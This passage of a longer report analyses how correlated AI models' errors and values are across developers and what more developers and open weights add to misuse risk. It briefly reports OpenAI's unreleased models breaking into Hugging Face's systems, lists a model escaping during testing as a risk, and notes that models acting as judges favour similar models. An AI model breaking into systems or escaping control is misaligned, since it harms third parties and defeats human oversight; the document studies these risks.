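Let each model's error have variance σ², and let any two models' errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent models it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

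*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models whose errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models. Fifty are equivalent to 1.96, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.

Real models come close to this example. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five models correlated at about 0.52, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

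Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

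The formula uses only the correlation between pairs of models, which does not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. One possibility is that either all three are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possible combinations equally likely, so all three fail together a quarter of the time. Another is that either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely combinations, so the three never all fail together.

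Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but the models were recent and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### What separate ownership removes

Separately owned models can resemble each other for at least five reasons. Developers collect much of the same text, so a common online mistake can reach all of them. Some start from the same open-weight base model. Some train on answers from a rival's model. In later training, most reward the kinds of answers people tend to prefer. Developers also compete on the same benchmarks, the standard tests customers use to compare models, so they have reason to work on the same skills.

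Separate ownership fully removes only the dependence on one company's decisions. Each developer can write its own instructions for raters, rules of behaviour and system prompts. It can also train its own base model and avoid distilling anyone else's, but separate ownership doesn't require this, and copying is cheaper. Even a developer that copies nobody trains on the same web text and tests against the same benchmarks as the others.

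Distillation seems to be common. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found high degrees of it in most of the models tested, with Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao among the exceptions. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Tighter American limits on chip exports are one reason. According to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers have recently turned to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distill. The open-weight models that are the main alternative to American companies' models may therefore have been trained partly on their output.

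Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake even if every developer trains carefully. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a group of qualified applicants so rare that a training sample may contain none of them. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss it 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members. Retraining, or adding developers who use the same sample, will not help because the sample contains no evidence about the group. With five independent samples, the chance that all five miss the group falls to 0.7%.

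### Wrong in the same way

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally plausible. Some are usually more plausible than others, so some of the excess is to be expected.

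More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a pair's agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2.2 points higher when the models shared a developer. Accuracy mattered less on Hugging Face, where a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

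Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They measured how much more two models agree than their accuracies would produce by chance, accounting for how confident each model was in each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

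Not all models share the same weaknesses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a cluster of eight models whose patterns of weaknesses across 62 tasks were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. In Kohli's test, by contrast, a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. How much two models' mistakes overlap may therefore depend on the task.

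Several researchers have compared pairs of models from the same family, usually the same developer, with pairs from different families. The last column below shows the result of the effective-number formula for five models at each correlation. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured errors in true-or-false judgements that they read from the models' internal activity. The other rows use the models' written answers.

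| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Worth of five models, same → different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 → 2.5 |

Choosing five developers instead of one adds between a tenth and half of an independent opinion, so separate ownership by itself does little to make models' mistakes on factual questions independent.

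### Hard questions or shared flaws

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes what such figures mean, arguing that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard.

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should match on 68%. But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the hard half each is right 60% of the time. They then match on every easy question and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The variation in difficulty alone produces the extra eight points, which could be mistaken for dependence between the models.

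Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method that psychologists use to score exams. It gives every question a difficulty and every model an ability, uses these to predict how often each model should be right, and counts as excess only the agreement that these predictions don't explain. Most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

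Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared failure to difficulty rather than to similarity among the models. Their own analysis showed this. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's reappeared, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard for everyone.

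They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of answers as independent, so researchers have to justify what they count as expected agreement. For Hugging Face's leaderboard, they conclude that some of the dependence is real, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers rather than the subjects they were good at. For HELM, they think the data cannot show whether the dependence is real.

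Kohli partly avoids the circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the gap between the nine models' performance and that of independent models, and no more than about a third in any dataset when Kohli divided the items more finely. Even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones. The items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so this doesn't refute Jo and colleagues, but it makes it unlikely that difficulty explains all of the shared error.

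Which explanation is right makes no difference to a user who relies on models agreeing. In the worked example, the two models' errors correlate at 0.25, so five such models would count as only 2.5 independent models, even though none has copied another. The explanation matters more for policy. If models fail together because they learned from the same sources, a developer with different sources would help, but if the questions are just hard, only a better model would.

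### When everyone chooses the better tool

Worries about monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same or very similar models, used to focus on rare shocks that could make many of them fail at once, as one disease can destroy a region's only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives everyone the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. The theorem needs two conditions:

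- When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave the best candidate behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. The two firms would nevertheless hire better people in total if neither used it.

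To see why, suppose the rival uses the algorithm, and the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own ranking. The firm prefers its own ranking, because if it hires second, it gets a new judgment of the remaining candidates instead of the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm gradually improves, at some point the firm would expect the same result from using either one. But if both firms switched to their own rankings at that point, each would do better whenever it hired second, because a less accurate rival would have gone first. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, each firm prefers to use it, even though both would still do better if they gave it up together.

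The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there is not grave, but leaves open how much harm monoculture does under other assumptions.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs. Firms were least likely to hire the best candidates when they all used one model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity.

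When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were unfair.

### Whether the errors reach people

Models' shared errors would do more damage if people adopted them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77, which would make them equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how much the models share flaws, because unexpected events cause errors for every forecaster. For example, two forecasters who both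 give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors without sharing any flaw.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later produced, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and were much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

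Programmers use AI heavily, and it has made some features of their work more alike while leaving others varied. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 entries to contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive program. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Its use rose much faster after ChatGPT's release, and by May 2026 it appeared in 92% of the entries that set such a number. Variable names and routine data handling also became more alike, but the contestants' overall approaches did not.

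Burtch suggests that people keep the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, and most work doesn't. If Burtch is right, assistants will make people more alike mainly on matters they haven't thought about. Those could include which considerations to include in an answer to a moral or political question.

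### What a second model's agreement is worth

Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues use the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of questions. They agree on 89.2% of questions, and 5.2% of those shared answers are wrong. A second model's agreement therefore cuts the risk of error from 10% to about 5%, compared with about 1% if the models were independent.

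Disagreement is more informative than agreement. The two models disagree on 10.8% of questions, and the first model is wrong on half of those, compared with 10% of all questions. A user who sees the models disagree therefore has good reason to check a source that is not a model.

Choosing a more accurate second model usually reduces shared errors more than choosing one from a different developer. In this example, lowering the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces shared errors from 4.6% to 3.7%, while halving both error rates reduces them to about 2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims under one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two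 models both accepted in their answers were false.

A second model is an even weaker check when it grades the first model's written answers. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Meta model.

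All these figures concern unintended mistakes. If an owner or a government deliberately slants one developer's model, other developers' models do not change unless they are trained on its answers. Comparing the models' answers may therefore reveal the new slant, even if it misses half of ordinary errors.

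## How much models from different developers differ in values

Switching from a slanted assistant to another helps a user little if both have the same slant. Researchers have compared models' answers to questionnaires about values, their treatment of politicians and governments, and the variety of their responses to open-ended prompts. Models from different developers look very alike in some of these comparisons and clearly different in others.

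### Answers to a values survey

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, politics, economics and social life. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 242 of its questions to 106 models. The researchers combined each question with 625 descriptions of a situation that varied in, for example, economic conditions and social norms, which made about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on ten values from a standard psychological theory, including achievement, tradition, security and "universalism", or concern for all people and for nature. They scored about 95,000 human respondents in the same way.

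Zhang and colleagues found that most models fell outside the range of national populations. No two countries were more than 0.484 apart on their scale, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Many of the leading models most resembled a type of respondent who prizes novelty, power and independence, which describes only 10.5% of people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models share a narrow core of values, and that closed models are the most alike.

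Their figures for individual models fit this conclusion less well. People's average distance from the global human average was 0.527.

| Model | Distance from the human average | Highest-scoring value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | universalism |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | achievement |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | stimulation (novelty) |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | stimulation |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | stimulation |
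| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | universalism |

Two models at similar distances from the average may still be far from each other, but the difference between two models' distances is the least they can be apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 must therefore be at least 1.505 − 0.608 = 0.897 apart, which is much more than the typical person's distance from the average. Closed models cover a wider range of distances (0.536 to 1.505) than open ones (0.410 to 1.146). Of the nine closed models that Zhang and colleagues list as closest to the novelty-seeking type, six are OpenAI's, so part of the apparent agreement is between models from the same developer.

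Zhang and colleagues' comparison of closed and open models partly compares large models with small ones. They class DeepSeek and Kimi as closed, although the developers release those models' weights, and the open models the paper lists individually have at most 14 billion parameters. They also report that about half of the models they examined closely varied less in their answers than any nation's population did. One person answering repeatedly would presumably vary less than a nation too, so this result is less striking than it sounds.

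Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires written for people may not capture a model's values well. A model's choices also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a hundred elephants or receiving a sum of money. The models chose either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

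The broad order of preferences hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none of them when it was given no context.

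Survey comparisons are better evidence about large differences in values than small ones. Models from different developers seem to agree on broad priorities, such as valuing saving a life over receiving money. On finer questions, models from two developers may differ no more than one model's answers differ between two tasks.

### Requests without a right answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for slogans, speeches and gift ideas. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score is 1 for identical texts, and it was between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated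 requests.

Jiang and colleagues found that when a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in rival countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, they found two main groups of answers, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

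*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a stricter comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a similar style, so they will score far higher than unrelated texts even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the original models, using only pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original study, even with a word-sampling method meant to increase variety.

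Some of the effect therefore remains, at two to three times the level that different ideas produce. But the 61% comes from comparing answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that rival models resemble one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the two groups. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving, and the rest used rarer comparisons. In new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used the river. Much of the variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors. Of the answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% used the river. The correction makes little difference to someone choosing between developers, since almost any developer's model will offer a river first. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and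 colleagues tried, so it makes models look more uniform than they usually are.

Rewording a request can add some variety without changing developers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Neither study shows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

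### Oak, hammer, serendipity

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one-word answers, which avoids the problem of scoring similarity, and includes a human comparison. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. By October, it covered 105 models from more than twenty developers and used 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", each put to most models eight times. For 28 of the requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

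Twenty of the categories also appear in an older study in which American students listed examples of each. On average, the most popular answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. In the 14 categories with full data, Parikh also gave each model one vote. The models' votes were as varied as if they had been spread equally over 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The students' task was slightly different because they were listing examples. They were also a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more. The students were more uniform than the models in two categories, occupations and countries. The difference was marginal for occupations, but 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

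Models from different developers often give similar answers. Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were. Each extra point means that other models gave those answers about half as often. Models from American frontier developers averaged 1.54, and those from Chinese developers averaged 1.59. Grok 4.5 was among the most conventional, at 1.17, although xAI promotes Grok as a political alternative to its rivals. Even models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree on the second. For instance, when models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

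Both the training text and later training contribute to this. Parikh tested the versions of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at each stage of training. In 68% of categories, the base model already gave the other models' most common answer the highest probability among the leading candidates. Training on sample answers then raised the share of the model's answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer questions at all. Developers can make different choices at this stage. Two DeepSeek models that started from the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23.

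Agreement about trees may be weak evidence of agreement on moral questions. When Parikh asked models to name a virtue, their answers were among the most varied in the census, and the most common answer, honesty, accounted for only 23%.

### Politicians in six languages

Models differ more on politics, especially when they come from different countries. In late 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. The request didn't indicate that opinions mattered. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the score depends on both how a model writes and how it judges writing.

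Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries rated such figures lower. The study's preprint (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists the people on whom American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese disagreed most. Most of those the American models rated higher were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated higher were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the developer and the language differ in this comparison, so it does not show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

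Models from the same country differed too. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences in how favourably American models treated progressive values, with Gemini the most favourable. Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users. Teuken, a small model from a German project that set out to reflect European values, differed clearly from the other models when it answered in French or Spanish. Developers can evidently give a model a different outlook without making it huge.

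This study used Grok 1.5, which came out before Musk's interventions of 2025. In the more recent study of models' default answers, liberals approved of the answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. American users therefore have at least one alternative on partisan questions. But Grok differs at least partly because its owner steered it, and plurality is supposed to protect people from that kind of steering.

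A developer's home country is a poor guide to its model's preferences on less partisan subjects. Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had better "vibes", cooler or more beautiful people, or a more interesting culture. Claude, France's Mistral and China's Qwen all leaned towards poorer countries, whereas an earlier audit found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured rich Western ones. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested also moved towards poorer countries when writing a video script.

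### Government news in the training text

A user who switches to a foreign developer may still be exposed to their own government's influence. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how that influence can reach models the government does not regulate, through training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from such articles 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their developers had trained on similar material.

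To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect partly carried over to other languages.

They then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. In a blinded evaluation, nine people judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% if language made no difference. This percentage measures how often the Chinese-language answer was judged more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was.

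The pattern extends beyond China. In a study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that where the media were less free, models favoured a country's government more in its own language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These are only correlations, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but the experiment with Llama 2 makes it plausible that the training text is responsible.

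Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to the official version of events, because there is less other text to dilute it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state media articles, finds that state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Even if a developer removed such articles from its training text, its model could still retrieve them through live search. Carragher and Carley found that questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

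*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* separates restrictions that a government imposes on companies from biases that models absorb from their training data. Users can avoid the restrictions by choosing a developer in another country, but this doesn't avoid the absorbed bias if foreign developers train on the same text, although bilingual users can ask in both languages. A government that wrote propaganda for newspaper readers may have influenced models by accident. Publishing articles in order to influence models is value capture, and a government can reach many developers at once this way without any developer's cooperation.

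### Whether shared values are a problem

Models can have similar values without having been captured. If every assistant refuses to help with a murder, the most likely explanation is that every developer has the same good reason. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, applies this argument to politics. He argues that when developers train models to be harmless, the models emphasize fairness and inclusion, which the left also values. When developers train them to be honest, he argues, the models agree with expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where parts of the right reject that consensus. He concludes that a well-trained model will lean left, and that researchers who call this a defect are arguing against safe training.

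The argument about honesty is strong where there is a factual answer. A model should not treat a false claim about vaccines as an open question just because one party's voters are more likely to believe it. The argument about harm is weaker, because people on the left and right often disagree about what counts as harm and whose harm matters most, as they do over abortion. Hagendorff himself notes that developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. Leaving them out may be defensible, but a few companies have made that choice for everyone.

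Broad acceptance of a model's values would be a better defence than its developer's good intentions, but acceptance varies by subject. Most people presumably approve of a model that values saving lives above money. The approval ratings suggest that conservatives are less satisfied than liberals with most models on American politics. The World Values Survey results also suggest that many models have unusual priorities, though the average person's priorities are not necessarily right either.

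Buyl and colleagues doubt that any model can be politically neutral. They cite the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs openly competing viewpoints more than it needs a neutral one. On that view, having all models share an outlook, even a reasonable one, would be a loss because users would never see a serious alternative.

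## What additional developers and open weights add to misuse risk

A new developer might give users the alternative they lack, but it could also release something dangerous. One developer that nobody has captured may be enough to expose a slant in everyone else's models, and one careless developer may be enough to make a dangerous capability available to anyone. The harm happens more easily than the benefit, because it takes only one person to misuse a published capability, while exposing a slant does little good until users hear about it and respond.

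### The arithmetic of lapses

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance of a serious lapse, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. If lapses are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* developers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 9.6% for five developers and 33% for twenty. If the 2% were an annual risk, five developers would have a 64% chance of at least one lapse within ten years. The same arithmetic makes several newspaper owners harder to capture than one, because only one of them has to stay independent.

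If lapses are perfectly correlated, either every developer has one or none does, so the chance of at least one lapse stays at 2% however many developers there are. This could happen if they all relied on the same flawed test for dangerous capabilities. Independence makes models more useful as checks on one another, but it also makes a lapse by at least one developer more likely.

The expected number of lapses among five developers is 0.1 whether or not the lapses are correlated. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one developer lapses, but more likely that several lapse together. That helps when the first lapse does nearly all the damage, as it would if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model. It doesn't help with everyday abuse such as fraud, because five lax services will serve more fraudsters than one.

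Some developers will also be less careful than others. If a sixth developer with a 10% chance of a lapse joins five with a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one lapse rises from 9.6% to 18.6%. Adding another five developers with a 2% chance each would have raised it by about as much. Competition may also raise every developer's chance of a lapse, if developers cut testing to keep pace with rivals.

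### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning developers can release too much. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose several developers have similar models, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing has a net value to society, *V*, that nobody knows. Each developer estimates it with a random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. The weights are therefore published whenever the most optimistic developer's estimate is positive, which can happen even if *V* is negative.

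If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is 1 − F(−*V*)ᴺ, where F(−*V*) is the chance that a single developer's error is too small to make publishing look worthwhile. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one developer working alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 97% with twenty. Publication depends only on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, whereas the average of many independent estimates would get closer to it.

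The result holds even though everyone in the model wants what is best for society. A company that also expects to profit from publishing will presumably be too optimistic more often. But the model assumes that errors are independent and that any developer can act alone. Developers who consult the same experts or share their test results will make more similar errors, so their number will matter less. The model also fits best when several developers reach a capability at about the same time, because if only one has it, only one developer can make the wrong decision.

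Developers who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to act only if one's estimate of the initiative's value exceeds 0.54 when two developers could act, and 1 when four could. Developers can also correct for the curse by voting. With five developers and *V* at −1, at least one publishes by mistake 58% of the time, but a majority would wrongly favour publishing only about 3% of the time. A law can also correct for it by giving the decision to one body. But national laws recreate the problem among governments, because the most optimistic government will allow what the others forbid.

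Their historical example of such a decision is an American magazine, the *Progressive*, publishing how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism then, and each kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced it together and justified publishing it by arguing that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. Unlike the article's readers, who still needed bomb material and a factory, someone who downloads a model's weights has a working tool.

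Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity" under which people hold back from acting alone. Galileo acted against the judgement of the institutions around him, as did many others now credited with progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them.

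Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. That leak is part of the case for having several newspapers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. A simpler answer for AI is to apply the principle only to dangerous capabilities and leave everyone free to publish evidence that a model is slanted.

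### Three ways a capability can spread

Whether an additional developer adds much risk depends on what it does with its model. People who argue about "proliferation" (the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders) often fail to distinguish three developments that carry different risks.

| What increases | What can go wrong | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | Weak safeguards, theft of weights, a model that escapes during testing | Improve safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, unless a thief has the weights |
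| Open-weight releases | Anyone can use the capability without supervision | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |
| People who modify released models | They strip out safeguards or specialise a model for crime | Nothing, and the developer may never find out |

Each additional closed developer gives a criminal another service to try after the others ban him, so protection is only as strong as the most permissive service's safeguards. It also gives thieves another set of weights to steal. Closed developers have serious lapses too, as OpenAI did when its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Still, a closed developer that discovers misuse can usually do something about it.

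The misuse risk from open weights depends more on the capability of the best model released than on the number of releases. Once ten downloadable models can perform a task, an eleventh adds little risk unless it is cheaper, smaller or noticeably better. Most of the added risk comes when a developer is the first to publish a model with a new dangerous skill. The lapse arithmetic applies to that first release, and again each time closed models acquire another such skill.

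The number of people modifying models hardly depends on the number of developers, because thousands of people can retrain a single popular release. Some will do so to remove a political slant and others to remove safeguards. A developer can't easily allow one kind of retraining and prevent the other, though it can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Someone can consistently want more developers and fewer dangerous releases. A fourth or fifth closed developer in a different country would add some protection against capture without making its model's weights public. An open-weight model that isn't good enough at biology or hacking to be dangerous would also add some protection.

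### How far open weights trail

The best evidence on how long dangerous skills stay under supervision comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for novices and some that normally require ten years' experience. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

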